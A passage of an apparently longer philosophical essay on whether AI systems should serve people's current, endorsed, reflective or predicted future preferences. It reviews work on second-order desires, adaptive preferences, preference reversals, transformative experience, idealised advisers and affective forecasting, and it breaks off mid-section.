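Few people would defend following current preferences if that meant serving every impulse. The usual way to avoid this is to distinguish first-order from second-order desires, as Frankfurt (1971) does in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not have some other desire. Frankfurt is most interested in cases where someone wants a particular desire to move them to act. An unwilling addict, for example, craves the drug but wants to act on the desire to abstain. Another addict may have the same conflicting desires and not care which one they act on. Frankfurt calls such a person a "wanton".

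The unwilling addict already has both the craving and the wish to resist it, and an AI can ask about both. It can therefore decline to help the addict get the drug without predicting anything. Endorsement differs in this way from a reflective preference, which the AI would have to extrapolate.

*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes someone who, at 1pm, would most like to spend five minutes on social media, would next prefer not to log on, and would least like to spend thirty minutes there. Once they have logged on, they want the thirty minutes. By 1:31pm they are back to their original ranking. An AI that aimed to satisfy the want it predicted they would have at 1:05pm would keep showing them posts, whereas one that followed what they endorsed at 1pm would offer to set a time limit.

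People can also endorse a change in their own values. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail would change him in this way. An AI could help him arrange that time because he already wants the change.

Endorsement is less useful for settling conflicts between what a person wants at different times of life. Someone who prefers a life without children may also be happy to have that preference, but if they adopt a child, both attitudes may reverse. It is also unclear why second-order desires, which are desires about what to want, should always take priority. If a man longs to sing but is embarrassed by the longing and wishes he didn't have it, perhaps he should get rid of the embarrassment instead.

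### The autonomy argument

Many philosophers understand autonomy as shaping one's own life. On this view, an AI that acts on someone's predicted values against their present ones wrongs them even if the prediction is right, because it has taken over a decision about who they will become. In one of Pettigrew's cases, a person is firmly against adopting a child, but the government pushes them into it with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. They come to love the child and are glad when they learn what the government did.

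This case passes Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's test for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. The test is whether the people affected approve by their own standards. The new parent does approve, but as Pettigrew points out, only because the nudge changed their values. Accurately predicting the parent's gratitude would therefore not have given the government permission to nudge them.

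The Russian's case is harder to settle by appealing to autonomy. His document takes away an option that his older self will want, and many theorists think that removing such options makes a person less autonomous. The document harms the older man if the self at each particular time should be autonomous, but if the whole person should be, binding himself may be part of directing his own life. Pettigrew leaves open which of the two should be autonomous.

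### What someone can correct today

In practice, it is also easier to check what people want now than what they will want later. If an AI thinks the nurse wants to stay in the Netherlands, it can ask her, and she can correct it before anything happens. If it predicts that in three years she will want to be living in Canada, nobody can check until the three years have passed and she has moved, giving up her job and her flat.

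Developers can reduce this problem by testing the forecaster on records of other people's lives, but those tests would show only how often it is wrong overall, not whether it is wrong about her. Asking her is also imperfect, because people do not always give the same answer twice, but an AI can easily ask again another day. The argument is weakest when the person cannot answer, as in decisions for patients who cannot communicate.

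A strict version of this view would leave every change of values to the user. The AI would supply facts, work out the best way to achieve what the user values now, and explain its plan, which the user could accept or reject. They could discuss values, but each should have a roughly equal chance of changing the other's mind, so that the AI could not win simply by being better at arguing. Unlike coherent extrapolated volition, this approach would never let the AI act on an idealised version of the user's wishes.

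The division of labour is hard to maintain, because facts can change values and the AI would choose which facts to present. An AI that never predicted changes in values also couldn't warn the young Russian that ideals like his often fade, which he needs to know to protect them. And if the rule had an exception for extremely dangerous values, as it probably should, the AI would have to make forecasts to know when it applied. It seems better to let the AI share its forecasts and let the user decide what to do about them.

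### Wanting little because little was on offer

The most serious problem for this view is that people can come to want little because they have been offered little. The social theorist Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences, and illustrated them with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster held that people adapt in this way unconsciously, in response to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

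A hospital cleaner whose employer has twice refused to train her as a nurse might say she never really wanted to be one, and ask an AI to help her plan a budget on her current wage. An AI that follows her current preference will help only with the budget. Checking whether she endorses the preference may not help, because she may have adapted what she endorses to her circumstances too. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that poverty and oppression can deform people's preferences so badly that satisfying them does not make their lives better. Her criticism extends to theories based on informed preferences, so giving the cleaner more information may not be enough.

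One reply is that people in poor circumstances often know what they are doing. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of Serene Khader's book of the same name, describes her view that oppressed people are agents who make reasonable choices among limited options. The cleaner may still want to be a nurse but have sensibly stopped applying. If so, the AI can tell her about a free course elsewhere and see whether she is interested. This works well if the course exists, but not if she has lost the wish so completely that the offer means nothing to her.

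Another reply depends on how the want arose. Someone who deliberately gives up an unreachable goal and learns to enjoy what they have differs from the fox because they know why their wants changed. The AI could suggest to the cleaner that the refusals may have affected what she wants, and ask whether she still stands by it. This respects her judgment more than overruling her would, but it is risky because she may have good reasons for her contentment. An AI that treated it as a symptom would insult people whom others already tend to ignore.

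Defenders of current preferences can also argue that serving future preferences could be worse. Pettigrew notes that Aneri's choice has the same structure as one between resisting oppression and learning to value it. With the same numbers and equal weights, learning to value it scores 7.3 and resisting scores 6, a result he calls intolerable. Using reflective preferences might avoid this, but only if the AI could work out what the person would want without the oppression.

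These replies give the AI good reasons to mention options and ask questions before accepting that someone wants little. They do not show that the cleaner's life is going well because she has what she wants. This matters more when an AI divides resources among many people. If a city used an AI to allocate training places by how much residents said they wanted them, it would give the fewest to people who had stopped hoping for a place.

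## The case that there is no settled future preference to predict

People who hold the third view think that forecasts of what someone will want often have nothing to be right or wrong about. They accept that the Dutch nurse will give some answer if a researcher asks her in three years where she wants to live. But her answer may depend on how the researcher asks and on what has happened to her since, and they doubt that it reflects a more basic fact about what she wants. They think reflective preferences are even less settled, because she could reflect in different ways and end up wanting different things.

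### How the question shapes the answer

Economists have usually assumed that people already have preferences, which their choices and prices reveal. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported experiments with pairs of bets which suggested that people often work out a preference only when someone asks for it. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tested the finding with pairs like this one:

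| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16.00 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Given a choice between a safe bet and a long shot, many people choose the safe bet. But when asked the lowest price they would accept for each bet, the same people often name a higher price for the long shot. Suppose a woman picks the safe bet but prices it at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. If those prices are what the bets are worth to her, a trader could sell her the long shot for $5, let her swap it for the safe bet she prefers, and buy that back for $3.50. She would then have neither bet and $1.50 less than she started with.

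In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Few people reversed in the opposite direction. The two psychologists found the same pattern in 1973 among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed their experiments to discredit this work as a challenge to economics. They suspected that the earlier participants had been careless because little was at stake, had misunderstood the task, or had distrusted psychologists. They therefore paid one group a fixed fee and let another play for real money. To get honest selling prices, they drew an offer at random. If the offer was at least as high as the person's stated price, the person sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise, they played the bet. Overstating the price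 could only make someone miss an offer they would have liked.

Among people who had chosen the safe bet, 56% of answers reversed when nothing was at stake and 70% when real money was. Among those who had chosen the long shot for real money, only 13% of answers reversed. Some economists have since questioned whether the usual measure of reversals shows that money made them more common, but Grether and Plott clearly failed to eliminate them.

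One common explanation is that people setting a price start from the size of the prize, which is also in dollars, and adjust too little for the chance of losing. When they choose, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to both the form of the question and randomness in people's choices. They also note that Cox and Grether (1996) reduced the number of reversals by having people bid repeatedly in auctions and see the results. After several rounds, people's prices mostly agreed with their choices.

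Reversals are so regular that a model could forecast both which bet a person will choose and what price they will put on each. But the person would choose one bet and price the other higher, so the two forecasts would not establish which bet they want. The nurse might likewise choose the Dutch job over the Canadian one, yet name a higher figure for the Canadian job when asked what each is worth to her. Correctly predicting one of these answers would not show that a model could predict the other.

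These experiments use bets of nearly equal value, and nobody would reverse a preference between winning $4 and winning $400. The auction results also suggest that practice gives people more consistent preferences. So the evidence is most relevant to close choices that people have little practice making. Choosing a country is often like this, since few people do it more than once or twice.

Sometimes people may not have a preference. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two experiments in which about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference do not allow. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* offers a model that allows for this, in which people judge the options by several separate values, try to weigh those values against one another, and then decide. Someone thinking of emigrating may not know how to weigh political freedom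 against material security, and then neither country is better by their own standards.

This is different from indifference. If the nurse were indifferent between the two jobs, an extra €100 a year for one of them should be enough to make her choose it. If it isn't, she has not yet decided how to weigh pay against friendship, and a forecaster who reports a 52% preference for Canada has misdescribed her.

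### Choices that change the person choosing

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices are hard in a way that more thought cannot fix. An experience can teach people something they could not have learned any other way, as when someone who has never seen colour sees red. It can also change what they care about most. Paul calls an experience transformative when it does both. Her main real-life example is having a first child. She also imagines an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted and say they love it, but that you cannot understand what it is like until you are one.

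On the usual account of rational choice, a person gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Paul argues that when an outcome's value depends on what it is like to live through, people cannot assign that value until they have lived through it. They also have to decide which values to use, since the parent or the vampire will have different ones from the person deciding.

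One reply is that people can ask others instead of imagining the outcome themselves. Harman has argued that people can learn from testimony how good an experience will be for them, even if they have no idea what it is like. Statistics can do the same on a larger scale. A couple could look at how thousands of similar couples felt before and after having a child, and a forecaster with enough data could find couples who were even more like them.

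Paul answers that an average is of limited use to someone who can't foresee whether they will respond as most people do. She also thinks people who rely on statistics alone give up something important. If a woman has always wanted a child and decides against it because a survey found that parents are less satisfied, she has ignored her own view of her life in one of its largest decisions. And the vampires' enthusiasm comes from people the change has already affected.

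Better forecasting weakens only the first of these answers, because an AI might predict how this particular woman would respond. Even so, Paul's argument only partly supports the claim that there is nothing to predict. There may well be a fact about what the woman will want in each case, but, as with Aneri's choice of career, knowing both facts would not tell her which values to decide by. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to find out what that life would be like and who she would become.

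### Can one adviser understand every life?

People who want AI to serve reflective preferences could reply that a fully informed version of the woman would understand both lives and could compare them. Ideal-adviser theories rest on this idea. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that it is unworkable because, if some facts about a life can be learned only by living it, the adviser must somehow live every life open to the person.

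Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of the argument, distinguishes two ways an adviser could live the lives being compared. In the serial version, the adviser lives them one after another and remembers them all. But earlier lives affect what later ones are like, so an adviser who has already been a surgeon and a rock star cannot learn what village life is like for somebody who has never left. In the amnesia version, the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. Each life then feels as it would to someone who had lived only that life, but the adviser will have judged the options differently in each one, and recovering the memories does not show how to combine those judgments.

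One of two related objections that Connie Rosati made in 1995, described in a review by Norlin (1995), is that people may have no reason to care what their adviser wants. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how her remarks affect them. But if she has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may mean as little to her as a chocolate lover's advice would to someone who hates chocolate.

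Rosati also objects that no such adviser could exist. Fully appreciating a life of sympathy for others requires a different personality from fully appreciating a life of stubborn insensitivity. An adviser who could take on both personalities would have none of its own, and so no basis for preferring either life.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati that a person's motivations include ideals about what kind of person to be. On this view, if the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, she already has a reason to listen to a kinder adviser. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that her objections don't apply if the adviser knows just what the person is capable of knowing.

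Gwern makes a similar point about Sobel, whose argument seems to require an adviser that never makes a mistake. No moral theory could meet that standard in every case, and people compare some lives easily. One commenter on the page gives the example of a day with a good book and a day of repeated attacks by angry baboons. Another suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. This seems the most plausible reply, but if it is right, there is no single answer for an AI to predict in such cases.

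The adviser's usefulness also depends on what it could explain to the person it advises. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that Lonnie-Plus, the informed version of Railton's sick traveller Lonnie, could not reasonably want Lonnie to have a desire he had no rational way of acquiring. Lonnie can easily learn that he is dehydrated. But if the nurse could come to want something only by living through ten other lives, her adviser could not reasonably want her to want it today.

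### Different idealisations, different values

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who later helped write Claude's constitution, finds the idea of an idealised self attractive but doubts that there is only one. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) begins with a robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in a known part of its code. Its programmers could make it smarter and better informed, then check that the goal hadn't changed. Human values are a tangle with no such part to check. Idealisation is supposed to turn that tangle into coherent values, so nobody can test it by checking whether it preserved the "true" ones.

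Suppose a novel turns most of its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert them too. They would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. Being fully informed seems to require reading it, but the result may also depend on what they read first. A perfect forecast of the conversion doesn't settle whether the altruist's idealised self should read the novel, because nobody disputes that the conversion would happen.

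Carlsmith considers several ways to choose the right idealisation, and none works well. Giving the person every fact still leaves them to decide how to weigh conflicting values. Using the method of reflection they favour today assumes that they favour only one and are not mistaken about it. Using the method their idealised self would favour is circular, and almost any process could produce a self who approves of it, as someone who has been successfully brainwashed usually approves of the brainwashing.

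The philosopher David Enoch has a more basic worry, which Gwern quotes. People make sure a watch has a good battery because they want it to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would not matter. Similarly, if a person's values are whatever reflection produces, it is hard to explain why some kinds of reflection are better than others.

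The best reply is to have the AI act only where many reasonable idealisations of a person agree. Yudkowsky's proposal already has the AI leave alone what people would still disagree about, and the same rule could apply to different versions of one person. Of 100 idealised versions of the nurse, 98 might refuse a job that involved mistreating patients, but only 55 might prefer Canada. A designer who thought the minority deserved more attention might count each of its members twice. The share refusing the abusive job would then fall only from 98% to 96% (98 out of 102), while the share preferring Canada would fall from 55% to 38% (55 out of 145). Designers who disagreed about how to idealise the nurse could therefore still agree that the nurse would refuse the abusive job, but not that the nurse would prefer Canada.

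Carlsmith accepts that there is probably some agreement of this kind. He doubts, for example, that many of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. Some defenders of extrapolation add that even a result chosen at random from a range of sensible procedures might be far better than the current world. That would be a good reason to use such a procedure, but not evidence that it had found what people really wanted.

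It is unclear how much would be left for the AI to act on. Experiments on whether deliberation brings people's views closer together offer some evidence, but they cannot reproduce ideal conditions. Agreement is also likely to be greatest on questions where people need little help, such as whether the nurse should mistreat patients.

Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their idealised selves as advisers. He describes a friend who was upset that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, even if every method of idealising him led to the same result. On this view, people partly create their values by choosing, so a prediction of what someone would choose cannot replace their actual choice.

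### Norms for the role

If there is often no settled preference to serve, an AI needs something else to guide it. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI should follow norms suited to its role. A general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, while a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. The assistant would still learn what its user wants, but the norms would determine how it used that information.

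A good assistant, in their account, does not assume it knows a person's preferences, or that what the person wants in one setting carries over to another. It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It lets people's values develop without manipulating them, and it refuses to harm others. If the nurse asked such an assistant about Canada, it could tell her how other migrants had fared and help her arrange a visit, but it would not steer her towards the country it predicted she would come to prefer.

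They point out that developers already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people compare a model's answers. These raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than whether they would want it themselves, though developers often say that the method aligns the model with human preferences. Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec also consist largely of norms for an assistant.

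Companies wrote those documents, but Zhi-Xuan and co-authors want the people AI affects to negotiate its norms. They expect this to be easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome. Groups that cannot agree could each use their own system, provided it does little harm to anyone else. An AI could also follow norms that people would agree to if they bargained. But this raises Carlsmith's problem again, because the result of an imaginary negotiation depends on who takes part, what they know and what happens if they fail to agree.

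In a research brief for the Technical University of Munich, Li supports the move towards norms and applies it to hospitals. Nurses may focus on caring for the whole patient and speaking up for them, while physicians may focus on diagnosis and treatment. Both professions accept principles such as respect for patients' autonomy, but a system trained on their pooled preferences could miss the differences between their roles. Developers who built a system for one role would not claim that it suits every setting.

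Norms can be flawed too. Li discusses a 2025 proposal by Edelman and colleagues for "thick" models of values, which include a justification for treating something as a norm. They warn that without this justification, an AI may adopt norms that arose from manipulation, addiction or unequal power. Such a model would help with the hospital cleaner who has stopped hoping to become a nurse, since an AI could ask why "people like her don't apply" had become the norm.

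Li also warns that negotiating norms takes work and that the results depend on whether a community has the institutions to do it well. Groups without such institutions could end up with AI that serves them worse, so a method meant to include more people might increase existing inequalities. Li cites research with historically disadvantaged groups in the United States whose rules for AI differed from developers' rules, which suggests that leaving these groups out would change the norms.

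## How far people misjudge their own future feelings, tastes and values

The argument from misprediction starts from the claim that people often get their future wants wrong. If people could foresee what they would come to want, they could allow for it before choosing, and the three views would conflict less often in practice. Much of the evidence for misprediction concerns feelings rather than wants. But people often decide what they want by imagining how it would make them feel, so an error about feelings can lead to a choice they later regret.

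### Expecting to feel worse than one does

Psychologists call a person's prediction of their own feelings an affective forecast. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and three colleagues reported six studies of such forecasts in *Immune Neglect* (1998). In one, some participants read a short summary of a newspaper story about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Others read the whole story, answered questions such as how well written it was, and then rated how they felt.

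The forecasters expected to feel much worse than the readers did. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) later put the gap at 0.95 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. It put the gap at 0.69 in the original paper's study of academics awaiting tenure decisions.

Gilbert and Wilson call this tendency to overestimate the effect of events the impact bias. Their two main explanations are that people underestimate how well they will cope, and that they focus on the imagined event and forget that other things will soon occupy them. Psychologists call the second of these focalism. When the Dutch nurse imagines moving to Canada, she thinks of saying goodbye at the airport, not of everyday tasks such as parking. In a 2000 study by Wilson and colleagues, college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness.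 Fans who first wrote out in detail how they would spend the days after the game made more moderate predictions, although these were still too extreme.

### How much of the error comes from the question

In most of these studies, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later, the researchers ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues argue that this procedure makes people look worse at forecasting than they are. Someone who has just imagined their candidate losing an election thinks they are being asked to predict how they will feel when they think about the loss. When the researcher later asks how they feel, they may not be thinking about the election.

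Three weeks before the 2008 presidential election, Levine and colleagues asked 394 American students to imagine that Barack Obama had won. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general, and half predicted how happy they would feel about his victory. The wording made almost no difference to the predictions. On a scale from 1 to 9, Obama's supporters gave averages of 7.43 and 7.50, and John McCain's supporters gave 3.01 and 3.06.

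After the 2008 US presidential election, how well students seemed to have predicted their happiness depended on the wording of the question. A few days after the vote, students who rated their happiness in general gave more moderate answers than they had predicted, by 0.48 standard deviations among Obama's supporters and 1.44 among McCain's. But when the question mentioned Obama's victory, McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than predicted.

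The researchers then gave another 200 students similar questions about the 2012 election and asked how they had interpreted the questions. Of those who had predicted how happy they would be in general, 75% said they had taken the question to mean how happy they would feel when the result came to mind.

In a study of midterm exams, most students did worse than they had expected, and about two thirds of the apparent error in these students' predictions of their happiness came from the way researchers usually ask. Students asked only about their happiness in general could think the question was about their grade. To make that misreading unlikely, the study had some students first predict how they would feel about the grade and say whether it would affect their overall mood. Among the students who did worse than expected, the gap between predicted and actual happiness was 1.94 points on a nine-point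 scale for those who got only the usual question and 0.63 points for those who answered the extra questions.

These results show that people's forecasts are accurate on average, but each person's forecast may still be wrong. In the election study, predicted and actual feelings about Obama's victory correlated at 0.89, but that combines the two candidates' supporters. Somebody who knew only which candidate each student preferred could have predicted much of the difference in their feelings. In the exam study, students' predicted and actual feelings about their grade correlated at only 0.31. Levine and colleagues point out that "lower than expected" covered everything from a slightly disappointing grade to a fail, which would weaken the correlation. Even so, the students' individual forecasts were often wrong, although their average forecast was almost exactly right.

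Levine and colleagues also combined the results of 84 earlier studies, which had nearly 10,000 participants in total. The table shows how far people's predictions exceeded the feelings they later reported, in standard deviations.

| Question about actual feelings | Immediately after the event | After a delay |
|---|---:|---:|
| How people felt in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| How people felt about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

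Only the 0.80 differs reliably from zero. But the 0.37 comes from just seven studies, and its plausible values range from about zero to 0.78, so people may well exaggerate how strongly they will feel about an event some time after it happens.

### The reply from Wilson and Gilbert

Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the impact bias is real. They objected that the analysis left out some studies, misclassified others, and included experiments designed to reduce the bias. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) recalculated their figures in response, in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. Leaving out the experiments designed to reduce the bias raises the 0.37 to 0.53. Using Wilson and Gilbert's recoding of four of the seven studies behind the −0.01 raises that figure to 0.50.

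Levine and colleagues reject Wilson and Gilbert's recoding because it changed individual studies without applying the same rules to all of them. The choice of coding matters because the two sides reach different results on whether people exaggerate their immediate feelings about an event. But the main result, that errors are larger when researchers wait and then ask about feelings in general, holds even without the experiments designed to reduce the bias.

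The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a delay. Wilson and Gilbert thought people who had answered a few questions, or waited two minutes, were obviously still thinking about the event. To test this, Levine and colleagues ran a study like the one about the child's death. Forecasters predicted their bad feelings would reach 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who had just finished the article reported 4.33, which was not reliably different from the forecast. Those who first answered questions about the writing reported 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video reported 2.93.

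This evidence partly supports both sides. As Levine and colleagues say, people predicted roughly how bad the article would make them feel. But the feeling weakened considerably within minutes, so a forecast of its peak was a poor guide to how they would feel for the rest of the afternoon. Someone who turns down a job because leaving home would be painful has to predict how they would feel long after the move, as well as how painful it would be at first.

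### How strongly and how often

In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (2019), Lench, Levine and colleagues asked separately about the strength of a feeling, how often people have it, and the event's effect on their mood. In their first study, 643 students predicted how they would feel two days after getting an exam grade. On nine-point scales, the students overestimated the strength of their feelings about the grade by 0.36 points, its effect on their mood by 0.55, and how often they would have those feelings by 1.16. On the usual question about feelings in general, they overestimated by 2.02 points.

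The researchers then followed 706 Americans before and after the 2016 presidential election, leaving out people who thought both candidates would be bad, or both good. Participants predicted the strength of their feelings about Donald Trump's victory almost perfectly, with an average error of 0.04 points. But they overestimated how much of the day those feelings would occupy, by about 14 percentage points. They also overestimated how much of the day they would spend in the mood they expected, by about 8 percentage points in the first days and 18 after three weeks. People whose mood forecasts were too extreme also tended to overestimate how much they would think about the result.

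The nurse may therefore correctly predict how sharply she will miss her friends when she thinks of them, but misjudge how often she will think of them. This is a narrower error than the early studies suggested, but it matters for a decision about where to live for years. She might correct it by asking other migrants how often they think about home. She would still have to decide how much those moments should count. She might reasonably refuse a life with a few hours of intense regret each month, even if she were quite happy most of the time.

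### Wrong about the level, better about the order

Whether people are good forecasters also depends on how researchers score their forecasts. Suppose Anna, Bram and Carla predict how unhappy they will be after failing an exam.

| | Predicted unhappiness | Actual unhappiness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anna | 8 | 5 |
| Bram | 6 | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | 3 |

The three people overestimate their unhappiness by 2 points on average, but their predictions put them in the right order, and the correlation between predicted and actual unhappiness is 1. An adviser who learned to halve every prediction and add one would get all three right.

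Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed the raw data from earlier studies and found that people were often wrong about the level of their future feelings, but that those who expected to feel worse than others generally did. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, Gosling says people are "not as hopeless as an initial reading of the literature" might suggest.

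The relationship is modest, however. Levine and colleagues report that Mathieu and Gosling found an average correlation of 0.28 across 16 studies, so people's forecasts accounted for about 8% of the variation in how they later felt. Some of the remaining variation is measurement noise. An AI therefore has reason to ask people how they expect to feel and then adjust the answer, because even a badly exaggerated forecast can contain information about the person.

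People don't always exaggerate their future feelings. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, asked 295 people about an event in their own lives that was almost certain to happen in four weeks, such as a grandson's first birthday or dinner with a mother-in-law. On a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), people predicted an average of 6.99 and reported 7.49 afterwards. The events went slightly better than expected, especially those they had chosen as negative examples. This half-point error may be small because people knew what was coming and the researchers asked specifically about the event.

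### Life satisfaction after major events

When people choose a country or a spouse, they usually care about how they will feel well beyond the next two days. Odermatt and Stutzer (2017), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, used a German household survey to study longer forecasts about more serious events. Each year from 1991 to 2004, respondents rated their current life satisfaction and predicted what it would be in five years. Neither question mentioned a particular event, so the misunderstanding that Levine and colleagues identified should not arise.

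The economists compared the forecast each person made in the first interview after an event with that person's satisfaction five years later. They adjusted for age and for each person's general tendency to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Widowed people made the largest error, underestimating their later satisfaction by an average of 0.634 points on an eleven-point scale. People who had become unemployed or disabled were also too pessimistic, and newly married people were too optimistic. People who had separated or divorced made no consistent error in either direction.

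A widow's forecast could be wrong because she underestimated her chance of finding a new partner, or how much she would get used to being alone. To separate these explanations, Odermatt and Stutzer looked at people who were still widowed five years later and found an error of similar size. So at least part of the error came from failing to foresee how people adapt, even though everyone in the study had already experienced the event. The nurse has a harder task, because before going to Canada she must predict both her reaction to it and her adjustment.

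Odermatt and Stutzer discuss several other explanations. A recently widowed person may feel uncomfortable telling an interviewer that they expect to be much happier in five years. People may also come to use the scale differently, so that after years of widowhood they give a 6 to a life they would once have rated 5. Part of the recovery recorded in the survey would then be a change in standards.

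Other economists using the same survey have found that people's errors in predicting their later satisfaction depend on age. Young people tend to be too optimistic, while older people gradually become too pessimistic. An adviser who knew only someone's age could therefore improve on that person's forecast.

A widow may be more satisfied with her life than she expected and still want her husband back as much as ever, so an AI that predicted her recovery would not have predicted what she wants.

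### Projection bias

Economists have a formula for a similar error about tastes. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin suppose that people know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. In their simplest model,

predicted utility = (1 − α) × true future utility + α × current utility.

The true future utility of a meal is what it will be worth to the person when they eat it, and its current utility is what it would be worth to them with the appetite they have now. The number α measures the bias. If α is 0, the person predicts their future tastes perfectly. If α is 1, they expect today's tastes to last, which is the no-change forecast.

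Suppose a hungry man is shopping for tomorrow, when he will be full from a large lunch. A ready meal would be worth €6 to him now but only €2 tomorrow. If the weight he gives his present hunger, α, is 0.5, he predicts a value of 0.5 × €2 + 0.5 × €6, or €4. If the meal costs €3, he buys it and regrets it tomorrow. With these figures, he makes this mistake whenever α is above 0.25.

In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen found this pattern among office workers in Amsterdam. The workers chose a snack to receive a week later, at a time of day when they could expect to be hungry or full. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack.

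| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Current hunger made a difference of 16 to 22 percentage points, although it had nothing to do with how hungry anyone would be a week later. But expected hunger made a larger difference, of 30 to 36 points. The workers knew their tastes would change and partly allowed for this, which is consistent with the formula.

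In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007), Michael Conlin, Ted O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang tested for projection bias in customers' orders for cold-weather clothing such as coats and gloves. If people project today's cold onto the coming weeks, they will order some items on cold days that prove less useful than they expected, and return them. The economists found that a drop of 30°F (about 17°C) in the temperature on the day of the order raised the probability of a return by 3.95%. Cold days reminding people that they need a coat would probably not explain the extra returns, because people who need one would tend to keep it.

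The effect is small, and hunger and weather are unusually simple. They change quickly, everybody has experienced the alternative, and mistakes have minor consequences. We can't use the value of α for coats to predict precisely how far the nurse will misjudge her taste for Canadian life. Her error may well be larger, because she has never lived there and has had no practice in predicting how she would like it.

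The shopper knows that he will eat a large lunch tomorrow, but he can't fully imagine not being hungry. His mistake, like the nurse's difficulty in imagining a Manitoba winter, doesn't come from a lack of facts. An AI that tells him about tomorrow's lunch will not change his mind unless he trusts its forecast more than his appetite. It might do better to suggest that he eat before deciding.

### The end-of-history illusion

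People may also underestimate how much their personalities and values will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 for *The End of History Illusion* (2013). According to 80,000 Hours' *We change more than we expect*, people first reported their current personality, values or preferences, then half answered as they thought they would have ten years earlier and half as they expected to ten years later.

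Researchers found that young, middle-aged and older people all remembered changing more over the past decade than they expected to change over the next. They compared, for example, how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds remembered changing since 30. They called the difference an illusion because people of every age seemed to think they had only now become the person they would remain.

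The researchers also asked one group how much they would pay to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, and the average answer was $129. They asked another group how much they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years earlier, and the average answer was $80. People seemed willing to overpay to indulge a present taste in the future.

The main objection is that Quoidbach and colleagues did not follow anyone for ten years. If 40-year-olds remember more change than 30-year-olds predict, the 30-year-olds may be underestimating how much they will change, or the 40-year-olds may be exaggerating how much they have changed. To tell which, researchers need people's predictions, their actual answers at the later date and their memories of their earlier answers.

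*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) measured all three kinds of change. It followed 155 American students for a year, and 203 students about to graduate for four months. The students rated their personality and the importance of ten values, and predicted the ratings they would give at the end. The graduating students also completed a second personality questionnaire and a short quiz, which made six sets of results.

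On average, students underestimated how much they would change by 0.72 standard deviations. They also remembered 0.51 standard deviations less change than their answers showed, which suggests that exaggerated memories do not explain the end-of-history result. As in the larger study, the students predicted less change than they later remembered, but the difference was only 0.18 standard deviations.

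### Why measured change can exceed real change

Two features of the comparison would produce an error of 0.72 standard deviations even among people who understood themselves perfectly. The error is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that people don't know how much they will change.

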